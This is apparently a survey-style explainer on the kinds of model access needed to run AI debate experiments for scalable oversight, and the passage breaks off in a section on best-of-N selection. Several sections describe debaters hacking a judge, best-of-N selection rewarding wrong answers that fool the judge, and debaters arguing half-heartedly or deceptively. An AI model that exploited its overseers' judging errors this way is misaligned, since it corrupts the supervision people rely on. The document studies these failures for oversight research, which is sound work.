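# What access to a language model is needed to run AI debate

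## AI debate, its parts, and the kinds of access to a model

AI debate is a game in which AI models argue about the answer to a question in front of a judge, and the judge picks the winner. The judge can be a person or another model, usually a weaker one. AI safety researchers study debate as a possible solution to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do.

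*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates debate with a question about holidays. A person, acting as judge, asks two models, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice objects that the person's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply to that, Bob wins. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, without comparing all the world's destinations or having thought of passports beforehand.

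### The 2018 proposal

In AI debate, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The debaters then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum (what one debater gains, the other loses), and each debater tries to maximise its probability of winning.

The case for debate starts from the limits of what people can judge. People can demonstrate some tasks, and they can recognise when others are done well, such as a robot's backflip, even if they cannot perform them. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second model could point out such a flaw, but its objection might also be flawed, so the first model needs a chance to reply, and so on. Judging the resulting dispute may be easier than answering the question. OpenAI's post *AI safety via debate*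 (2018), which announced the paper, compared the debaters to expert witnesses trying to convince a jury.

AI debate depends on the claim, made by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. Where it holds, they hope both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at any Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

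Irving and colleagues also draw a mathematical analogy in which the judge is an algorithm H that answers yes or no in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Given only a question q, H can settle the problems in the class P. If a model may supply a supporting statement x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), which covers NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to check. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that Alice has a statement x such that the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which includes perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. The result assumes that the debaters play optimally and have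 unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues do not expect real models to achieve this.

Optimal play matters in practice too. The full reasoning behind an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows only one path through it. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their moves well. Similarly, an amateur can learn from a single game of Go which of two professionals is probably stronger, but only because both play well.

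The 2018 proposal uses debate to train a model. The model argues both sides, receives rewards based on the judge's verdicts, and improves by debating its own latest version. This is self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. After training, the model can simply state its answer without a debate. Many experiments called debate, however, only prompt already trained models to argue. Even the 2018 paper's own machine experiment, on images of handwritten digits, trained no debaters and chose their moves by tree search against a fixed judge.

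OpenAI listed several ways the training could fail. Self-play is not guaranteed to reach optimal play or true statements, and people may be poor judges who believe what they want to believe. A debater trained to win against such a judge could learn judge hacking, which means exploiting the judge's errors to win more often without giving more correct answers.

### Consultancy and two forms of debate

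To test whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this baseline, using a lone expert who had a 50 percent chance of arguing for the correct answer. Consultancy also resembles ordinary use of a chatbot. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of its judge.

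Because the consultant is assigned the correct answer 50 percent of the time, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right half the time, however knowledgeable the consultant is. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, warned that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They also ran open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose. In that version, the same judge is right as often as the consultant, which can be most of the time for a strong model. A reported advantage of debate over consultancy therefore means little unless the reader knows which version the experimenters used.

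Debate comes in two main forms. In two-sided debate with assigned answers, the experimenters take a question with one correct and one incorrect option and give one to each debater, so one debater must argue for something false. This departs from the 2018 rules, under which no debater has to lie. Kenton and colleagues (2024) moved closer to those rules with open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it prefers and the other is assigned the opposite one.

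In proposer-critic debate, one debater proposes an answer, the other criticises it, and the judge decides whether the proposal is correct. This format doesn't need a list of options, so it suits mathematical problems and code. The critic's incentives vary between experiments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree with the proposal, and both debaters could win or lose together. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, set the critic's reward to one minus the proposer's. One prompt they tried told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still received a higher reward when the judge rejected the proposal.

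The two forms also differ in what training can improve. When the experimenters assign the answers, a debater can only learn to argue better. A proposer writes its own answer, so training can also change the answer, which is what a later user will want.

### The three parts of a debate experiment

An experiment on debate can contain up to three parts, each with its own inputs and outputs.

Debater optimisation uses some measure of what wins to make a debater more likely to win. Experimenters may write a better prompt or use best-of-N, which means drawing N responses and keeping the one that a scorer rates highest. Kenton and colleagues (2024) drew four drafts of each speech from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and then prompted the same model to pick the most persuasive. Training also makes a debater more likely to win, but unlike these methods it changes the model, and it needs so much more access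 that it is best counted as a separate part of AI debate.

Judge scoring turns the text of a debate into a number. The simplest score is a single verdict, one or zero. If the judge is a model, the experimenters can run it several times and use the share of verdicts that favour the proposer, so k favourable verdicts out of n give a score of r = k/n. Alternatively, they can use the probability the model assigns to its verdict. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and some interfaces return the logarithm of that probability. If the log-probability of the token "correct" is −0.22, the judge's probability that the proposal is correct is e^−0.22, or about 0.80.

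Training on outcomes takes debates together with their scores and gives back changed weights, the weights being the numbers inside a model that determine its behaviour. In its simplest textbook form, the rule is

θ ← θ + α (r − b) ∇ log π(y)

Here θ is the debater's weights, y is the speech it wrote, π(y) is the probability it gave to that speech, r is the score, b is an average score, and α is a small step size. The gradient, ∇ log π(y), is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises log π(y) fastest. The update makes a speech more likely if it scored above average and less likely if it scored below.

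Kenton and colleagues (2026) combined the parts in one training run. A single model wrote both the solutions and the critiques. A weaker judge voted eight times on each debate, and each side's reward was its share of the votes, so six votes for the proposer gave the proposer 0.75 and the critic 0.25. A proprietary training algorithm then updated that model's weights using both the solutions and the critiques, while the judge stayed frozen. Elasky and colleagues did no training and measured how well judges scored debates between already trained models.

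### Five kinds of access

Which parts of AI debate a researcher can run depends on what the model's owner permits. Users can reach a closed model only through its maker's service, typically an API, which lets a program send requests to the company's servers. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. The kinds of access differ in what the user can send and what the user gets back.

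| Access | What the user sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | A list of messages | One text |
| Repeated sampling | The same messages, N times | N texts that differ by chance |
| Log-probabilities | Messages, with a request for log-probabilities | A text, and a log-probability for each of its tokens |
| Fine-tuning API | Training examples, or prompts with a rule for scoring the responses | A trained model that the user can call; its weights stay on the provider's servers |
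| Full weights | Nothing, since the user holds the parameters | Everything the model computes, including internal states and gradients |

One call can cover the first three kinds of access. In OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the user sends messages and receives text. The user can also request up to 128 responses at once with the "n" setting and the log-probabilities of the output tokens with "logprobs", though support for these settings varies by model. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a similar call to Claude models, but "n" must be exactly 1 and the service ignores requests for log-probabilities. A researcher can still sample Claude repeatedly by making more calls. Repeated sampling is thus mostly prompt-only access with a larger budget, but it is worth listing separately because it shows how a model's responses vary.

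Fine-tuning uses different calls. The user starts a training job on the provider's servers and later receives access to the trained model. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference also includes commands for graders, which score a model's responses during training. A grader could use a debate judge's verdict as the score, if the provider's rules allow it.

Auditors often speak of black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but the kinds of access only partly fit the single scale these terms suggest. Prompting is the least access, since every other kind includes it, and full weights are the most, since a person who has them can reproduce all the other kinds on their own hardware. The kinds in between have no consistent order.

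In late 2026, a new OpenAI customer can get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, but cannot train it or any other OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, users can request log-probabilities only if they switch the model's reasoning off, which Luna allows but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers on January 6, 2027.

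An example of the reverse case, training without log-probabilities, is OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini, which the company retired on October 23, 2026. The evidence here is thinner, just two users' posts on OpenAI's developer forum. *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* names o4-mini as the only model then open to reinforcement learning, or training on scores. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* reports that OpenAI had returned no log-probabilities for any reasoning model since o1-preview. Together, the posts mean that customers could train o4-mini on scores but could not see the probabilities it assigned to its own words.

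The training rule above explains why a user can have one of the two permissions without the other. An interface that returns log-probabilities gives the user the value of log π(y) for a text, but training needs its gradient, which nobody can recover from that value alone. A provider can compute the gradient on its own servers and update the weights without showing the customer the value or the gradient.

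### Access role by role

Different models can fill the roles in a debate, so the access needed should be considered separately for the proposer, the critic and the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro for their debaters and the open-weight Gemma 7B as one of their judges. Although they worked at Google DeepMind, which developed both models, they had no log-probabilities from the debater, which is one reason they selected drafts by prompting.

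Pairing models with different levels of access allows more experiments than the more restricted model would allow alone. With a closed debater and an open-weight judge, a researcher can read the judge's exact probabilities and use them to choose among the debater's drafts, even though the debater returns only text. A trainable debater can also be paired with a closed judge. In the training run by Kenton and colleagues (2026), the debater's weights had to change, but the judge, the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, only had to answer the same prompt eight times, so repeated sampling would have been enough access to it. Training a debater requires training access to it, whichever judge is used. In self-play, this means training access to the one model that argues both sides.

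That limit affects what a result can show. Kenton and colleagues (2024) note that, in theory, debate gives accurate supervision only once debaters trained on the judge's signal have converged, and they describe their own experiments with prompted models as a proxy for this. Such experiments can show how well a judge handles the arguments that today's models make when prompted, but a debater trained on thousands of that judge's verdicts may argue quite differently. We therefore need to know, for each kind of access, which of the three parts a researcher can run and how much the result reveals about debaters trained to win.

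## Prompt-only access: one debate per question

Prompt-only access is enough to run a complete debate. A researcher writes instructions for each role, sends them to the model in separate calls, and copies each reply into the next call. The researcher cannot train the debaters and can improve them only by rewriting their prompts.

### Running a debate with prompts

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) built their debates from pairs of statements about little-known technology, one true and one false. In one pair, about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement was that the policy restrained an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and was prompted separately to defend each statement in three turns of at most 100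 words each.

The researcher's program has to keep the transcript, because the model receives only what each call contains. In the first round, neither debater's prompt includes the other's speech. After each of the first two rounds, the program adds both speeches to the transcript and sends it to both debaters for the next round. Finally, it sends all six speeches to the judge and asks which statement is true, for a total of seven calls. Carro and colleagues added an eighth call at the start, asking the judge for an answer before the debate so that they could see whether the debate changed it.

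They had the debaters speak simultaneously because their earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second. The order on the page can also sway a judge, so they made a second copy of every debate with the two speeches in each round swapped. Swapping the speeches only requires rearranging text, and it turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates.

Many models produce lengthy reasoning before they reply. The judge shouldn't see a debater's private reasoning, since it might include an admission that the debater's side is wrong. Current interfaces return the reasoning separately from the reply, if at all, so the program can leave it out of the transcript. The judge's verdict also comes back as text, and the program extracts the chosen side from it. The program gets no measure of how close the decision was unless the judge's prompt requests a confidence level.

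Elasky and colleagues ran proposer-critic debates in a similar way. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic read it and said whether it agreed. Both then gave two rounds of speeches, and the judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers pasted the same solution into every format they compared, including consultancy, so any difference between the judge's verdicts came from the extra speeches and not from a better solution.

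A debate run this way is fairly cheap. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each of seven calls produced 2,000 tokens, including reasoning, the output for one debate would cost about 56 cents and the input a few cents more.

### When a critic helps the judge

Earlier prompt-only results gave little reason to expect debate to help much when the judge can see everything the debaters see. Debate did best on reading-comprehension tests in which only the debaters could read the passage, so the judge may have benefited mainly from their quotations. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, code and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did little better on these problems than letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy when the judge was the same model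 as the debaters or a much weaker one.

Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks without hidden material and paired five debaters with weaker judges. The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one.

They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each class of solution, correct and incorrect,

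F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of solutions in the class that the judge labelled rightly, FP is the number it wrongly put in the class, and FN is the number it wrongly left out. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Plain accuracy would flatter a judge that checks nothing. Qwen3.5-122B solved about 74 percent of the programming problems when asked directly, so a judge that accepted all its solutions would be right about 74 percent of the time. The same judge would have an F1 of 0.85 on correct solutions and 0 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of only 0.42.

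| Task | Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 | Judge did its own check, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

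Debate clearly helped in three pairings. In the other two, the difference could have been due to chance, although the experiment could have missed a gain of three to five points. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Accepting wrong solutions is the error that matters most if the verdicts are used to train a model, because it rewards bad work. The consultant's defence, by contrast, made judges more likely to agree with the solution whether or not it was right. When Elasky and colleagues let two consultants each defend their own solution to the programming problems, one judge did no better than with a single consultant and the other did worse.

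The judge's own skill at the task doesn't explain why debate helped only some judges. Gemini 3 Flash solved one puzzle in eight by itself and gained 14 points from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59 percent of the programming problems and gained nothing. Debate can also fail when checking a solution is easier than finding one. All the debaters were better at checking than at solving, including those in the two pairings where debate failed.

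The pairings did differ in whether the critic could tell correct from incorrect solutions better than the judge could by reading the solution alone. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the weaker Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so these critics could add almost nothing to their judges' own assessments.

The judge must also check what the critic claims. With only a consultant, gpt-oss-20B usually worked through the problem before reaching a correct verdict, but once a critic joined in, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The two pairings with weak critics were also the two in which the judges stopped checking, so the experiment can't show how much each failure mattered. It also covered only five pairings, and Elasky and colleagues present the condition as a hypothesis. The hypothesis is still useful, because anyone who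 can prompt both models can test it before relying on their debates.

The gain from debate depends heavily on how good the judge is without a critic. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the smaller Qwen3.5-35B as judge of the same debates, macro-F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.81 for consultancy but stayed at about 0.84 for debate, so the gain from debate fell from 14 points to 3.

Changing the judge's prompt had a similar effect. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example. In some debates where both sides agreed that a correct solution was correct, the judge invented a counterexample, often with an arithmetic mistake, and overruled them both. Without those instructions, Qwen3.5-35B did much better in consultancy and the gain from debate shrank to 7.3 points, which is the lower end of the paper's range of 7 to 16 points. About half of the original gain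 on that pairing came from a prompt that lowered the baseline. The two puzzle pairings used only the original style of prompt, so their gains may also be too high.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairings, 94 to 99 percent of verdicts were the same whether judges read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. For labelling solutions, a full debate can therefore be replaced with three calls, one each for the solution, the critique and the verdict.

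This fits poorly with the 2018 argument that the reply matters because an objection may be wrong. But these critics rarely raised false objections, so the proposer had little to rebut. They mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, especially on the puzzles. A critic trained to win would have a reason to invent flaws, and replies might then be worth including. Elasky and colleagues likewise limit their finding to debates without training.

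The critics' honesty may also have inflated the judges' scores. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within three points of the critic's, so a judge that simply copied the critic would have done about as well. These judges did check the critics' claims, but no critic had been rewarded for misleading them, so the scores don't show how well those checks would work against a critic that had.

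### People and models as judges

A judge can, in principle, check the solution to a programming problem or puzzle from what is on the page, but a judge who doesn't know the facts behind a claim about aviation policy can rely only on the debaters. Carro and colleagues tested the second case with both people and models.

The participants were recruited online and chosen so that about half held a mistaken general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft never existed. The 507 human judgments come from five experiments, which included group discussions and a consultancy baseline. In the main debate experiment, where each person read one debate and decided alone, accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. In consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

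The rise is encouraging, but part of it only brought the debate group up to the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and the group finished about eight points above that. It began ten points behind the consultancy group and finished only nine points ahead. Debate seems to have corrected some false beliefs, but these judges were still wrong on more than two questions in five.

People's confidence helped show which answers to trust. Across the debate and discussion experiments, people who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 after the debate were right 75 percent of the time, but only 28 percent of judgments reached that level. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

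The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though a change that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed. Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, dropped from 72 to 48 percent, which is no better than guessing.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models had probably learned most of the facts in training, so a debate could add little and might confuse them. This explanation fits the finding on critics and judges in code and puzzles, but it doesn't explain Gemma's collapse, since Gemma had more to learn than the others. A very weak judge may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one.

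To imitate people with false beliefs, they also gave model judges a false general belief in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13 percent of questions correctly before the debate and 8 percent after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 4 to 20 percent. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the judge to answer from its assigned viewpoint but also to abandon that viewpoint if the debate gave strong enough reasons. The results may partly reflect which instruction each model gave priority to.

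### What the newest interfaces withhold

Researchers who want to repeat such experiments on the newest closed models have less control than they had with earlier ones. For example, they can no longer set the temperature, which determines how much chance enters a model's choice of words. At temperature 0 a model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens according to their computed probabilities. Carro and colleagues ran their closed judges at 0 to minimize chance in the verdicts.

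Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users of those models to omit the temperature setting. Anthropic also rejects any temperature other than the default for Claude Opus 5. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature Amazon's cloud customers may set for that model. As with log-probabilities, OpenAI supports temperature on GPT-6 models only when reasoning is off, so users can't set it for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

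This makes a judge's verdicts noisier. Suppose a judge has a 70 percent chance of choosing the true statement on some question. If the researcher asks it twice, with no debate in between, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. An experiment that compares answers before and after a debate will therefore include many changed answers that the debate didn't cause. These changes cancel out over enough questions, so the researcher needs more questions or several verdicts on each.

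Anthropic's interface also used to let the user write the first words of the model's reply and have the model continue from there. A researcher could start a debater's speech with "The policy focused on exploratory research because", which made it hard for the model to refuse or change sides. A judge's reply could start with "The true statement is", so that the verdict came next. The interface now returns an error for such requests to Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic advises users to put instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. This change matters little for the judge, because the interface can still require a fixed format with a field for the verdict. It is harder to keep a debater on its assigned side with instructions alone.

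The most serious restriction is probably the one on visible reasoning. Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much to reason, and the user can't switch the reasoning off or see more than a summary of it. Anthropic explains that the full version comes back only as encrypted blocks, which the user can return to the model but can't read. OpenAI's *Model guidance* describes similar encrypted items for GPT-5.6. This keeps the reasoning away from the judge. But when a debater defends a false statement, the researcher would like to know whether the model's reasoning identified it as false, and a summary may leave that out.

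Researchers may also need to see how a judge reached its verdict. Elasky and colleagues identified the judges that did their own checking by reading the derivations in their written verdicts. A judge that does this work in hidden reasoning may write only a short verdict, which leaves little to review. Asking it to write everything out may not work either. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a safety filter can block prompts that ask Claude to reproduce its reasoning in the reply. Common triggers include a scratchpad section and a "reasoning" field in structured output, and a researcher might well put either in a debate prompt. Users may still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, so a researcher can ask the judge for the counterexample behind its verdict. The researcher can then check the counterexample, but can't tell whether the judge worked it out or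 copied it from the critic.

Hidden reasoning also makes transcripts harder to handle. If a researcher changes an earlier message, say by swapping two speeches, and then sends back Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning from later in the conversation, Anthropic returns an error. The simplest solution is to paste the whole transcript into a fresh call for every speech. The debater then writes its second speech without the private reasoning behind its first, and may lose track of its plan. GPT-5.6 carries earlier reasoning forward unless the user limits it to the current turn. Debaters may argue differently with and without their earlier reasoning, so two experiments on the same model can get different results because of how they handle that reasoning.

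The limit on speech length has to go in the prompt. The cap on output tokens covers both reasoning and reply, so a tight cap meant to keep speeches short can cut off Claude Fable 5.2 before it starts its speech.

Safety filters can also stop a debate on a dangerous subject. Anthropic's filters cover biological and cyber harm, among other categories, and sometimes block harmless work in those fields. A researcher can have another Claude model answer a blocked request automatically, but the debate may then be between two different models. For about an hour afterwards, the interface can send later turns of the same conversation straight to the substitute. Each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, which the researcher needs to record for every speech.

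Users lose access to a model when its provider retires it. Anthropic removed Claude Sonnet 4, one of the judges in the October 2026 study, from its API on June 15, 2026, according to *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, a customer notice from the automation company Make. By the time the study appeared, nobody could repeat its Sonnet 4 results through that API. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, according to its *Model deprecations*, which is enough time to finish an experiment but not for others to replicate it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, and it lists limits on research among the downsides of retirement in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

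Publishing the debates solves part of the problem, because anyone can then give the old debates to a new judge. Carro and colleagues released their data and code, and Elasky and colleagues included saved outputs from each round in their release. But testing how a retired judge would handle a new debate still requires the model itself. The Qwen and gpt-oss pairings avoid this problem because their weights are public.

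### Debaters told to defend a false answer

When experimenters assign the sides, one debater has to argue for a statement it probably takes to be false. Companies train their models to be truthful and may also train them to decline some requests, so a deployed model may not argue that side well.

The model may refuse outright to argue a position, leaving the researcher without a debate on that question. The missing questions are unlikely to be a random sample, since a model is more likely to refuse to argue that a medicine is safe than that a treaty dates from 1974. A refusal written by the model is returned in the same form as any other speech, so a program that doesn't check for refusals will pass it to the judge as an argument.

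Half-hearted argument is harder to detect. A debater may produce a normal-looking speech that concedes the main point or leaves out the best evidence for its side. This makes debate look better than it is, because the judge picks the true statement when the debater opposing it barely tried. There is some reason to expect half-hearted argument. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier paper of their own which, according to its title, found that AI debaters are more persuasive when arguing in line with their own beliefs.

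The two debaters may also drift towards a shared position. If the statements allow some latitude, the debater on the false side can reinterpret its statement until it agrees with the true one, so the judge reads the same view twice. To prevent this, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to the general belief behind its statement. The debater defending the claim about exploratory research, for example, had to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. This keeps the sides apart, but a debater can follow the rule and still argue badly. Some of the improvement among human judges may therefore come from Claude Opus 4.5 being worse at defending false statements than true ones. Carro and colleagues say that their results concern average debates, not the worst that a debater could do.

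Formats in which debaters choose their own position avoid most of these problems. In the study of code and puzzles, proposers defended solutions they had written themselves, and critics could agree with them. No debater had to argue against its own assessment, which also made consultancy a fairer baseline. The open debate of Kenton and colleagues (2024) only partly avoids the problems, because the second debater still has to oppose whatever the first one chooses.

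The drawback is that no debater sets out to deceive. If the proposer makes an honest mistake and the critic misses it, both debaters end up supporting a wrong answer. The setup also never tests the case debate is meant to handle, in which a capable model knows its answer is false and wants the judge to accept it. Assigning sides at least imitates that case, even if a truthful model argues poorly for an answer it believes is false. To get a more committed deceiver, a researcher needs a version of the model without the usual refusal training, or has to train a debater to win.

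Telling a debater to be persuasive is a weak substitute for training it on the judge's verdicts. The prompt gives the debater a goal but no information about what persuades the judge, and the debater never learns whether its last speech worked. One debate per question therefore measures how the model and the judge behave before the model is trained to win. A judge that does badly against these debaters will probably do badly against better ones, but a judge that does well may still fail against debaters trained on its verdicts.

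## Repeated sampling: stronger debaters without training

A model's answers to the same prompt vary, and some will persuade a judge better than others. Best-of-N sampling strengthens a debater by generating several answers and selecting the one rated most persuasive, without changing the model's weights. The selection uses information about what persuades the judge, which an instruction to be persuasive doesn't provide. Outsiders can use this method on closed models that they cannot train, so it matters how well it imitates training.

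### How selection changes a model's answers

Suppose a researcher draws a pool of N answers to one question, has a judge score each, and ranks them from 1 (lowest score) to N (highest). Best-of-n then picks n answers from the pool at random, with replacement, and keeps the one with the highest rank. The kept answer has rank r or lower only if all n picks do, which happens with probability (r/N)^n. Subtracting the probability that all n picks rank below r leaves the probability that the kept answer has exactly rank r:

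P(r) = (r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

With four answers and two picks, the probabilities from the lowest rank to the highest are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16. More picks shift more of the probability to the highest rank.

| Rank of the answer | One pick | Two picks | Three picks | Ten picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest score) | 25% | 44% | 58% | 94% |
| 3 | 25% | 31% | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 11% | 0.1% |
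| 1 (lowest score) | 25% | 6% | 2% | under 0.1% |

The formula also saves money, because once the judge has scored the pool, the researcher can calculate the result for any n without further calls.

Stronger selection always raises the average score, but its effect on accuracy depends on where the correct answers fall in the ranking. Suppose a debater is equally likely to give any of four answers, ranked from 1 to 4 by the judge's score, with 4 the highest. Only the answer at rank 3 is correct, and the one at rank 4 is wrong but fools the judge. Accuracy rises from 25 percent with one sample to 31 percent with two, then falls to 6 percent with ten. Selection can therefore hack the judge even when no model is trained. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this rise and fall as a common trend in best-of-N sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports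 experiments that selected answers using scoring models trained to imitate a "true" score. Hacking was worse when the scoring models had learned from less data or from noisy labels, and in some cases true quality fell as soon as selection began.

Researchers measure how far selection moves a model from its original behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made it, and then average over the answers that selection produces. The usual formula treats an answer's position in the ranking as a number u between 0 and 1. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is then

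∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

At n = 10 the formula gives 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, using natural logarithms, so a selected answer is typically about four times as likely as it was without selection. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability. Making the better answer certain only doubles its probability, so the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact when the model almost never produces the same answer twice, as with long speeches.

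They also showed that a best-of-n answer outscores a fresh answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 91 percent for n = 10. Raising n from 10 to 1,000 takes a hundred times as many samples but only about quadruples the bound on the divergence, to 5.9.

### Choosing the more persuasive speech

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, were among the first to use best-of-N in debate. Their questions were about science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Debaters who could read the story each defended an assigned answer for three rounds before a judge who couldn't read it. A program marked every quotation that matched the story word for word.

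The debater wrote up to 32 versions of each speech. GPT-4-Turbo then rated how persuasive a judge would find each version, and its log-probabilities served as the scores. Like the judge, it couldn't see the story. The program kept the highest-scoring version. The debaters, which included Claude 2.1, only had to return text.

As selection made debaters and consultants more persuasive, judges became more accurate after debates and less accurate after consultancy. With GPT-4-Turbo arguing at best-of-16, model judges were right 76 percent of the time after debates and 54 percent after consultancy. Human judges reached 88 and 78 percent. With no help, model judges were right 48 percent of the time and human judges 60 percent.

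Khan and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that selection in debates helped the debater with the correct answer more than its opponent. A consultant already argued well for correct answers, so selection mostly improved its case for wrong ones. The pattern also held with judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, which makes it less likely that the selected speeches were persuasive only because of that model's quirks. Persuasiveness stopped improving beyond best-of-16, but the best-of-32 runs also used a higher temperature, which may have been the cause.

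Part of the benefit probably comes from the judge not being able to read the story. More persuasive debaters used more verified quotations, so selection showed the judge more of the story. When Khan and colleagues varied what debaters could submit, judges did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Selection can't help this way on a programming problem where the judge already sees everything. The experimenters also assigned the answers, so sampling could improve only the arguments.

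### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

A later experiment removed both of these limits by having the proposer write its own solutions and letting the judge see the whole problem. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group that works on scalable oversight, applied best-of-N to proposer-critic debate. They measured how often the selected solution was correct, rather than how often the judge was right. A judge that is often wrong can still improve the proposer if it tends to score correct solutions higher than incorrect ones.

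For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. An open-weight judge, Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

Selection then works from the end of the debate back to the start. For each solution, the critic favours the critiques that lower the judge's score most. The solution's value is the average score under those critiques, and the proposer favours the solutions with the highest values. If the debate includes rebuttals, the proposer first selects its best replies to each critique.

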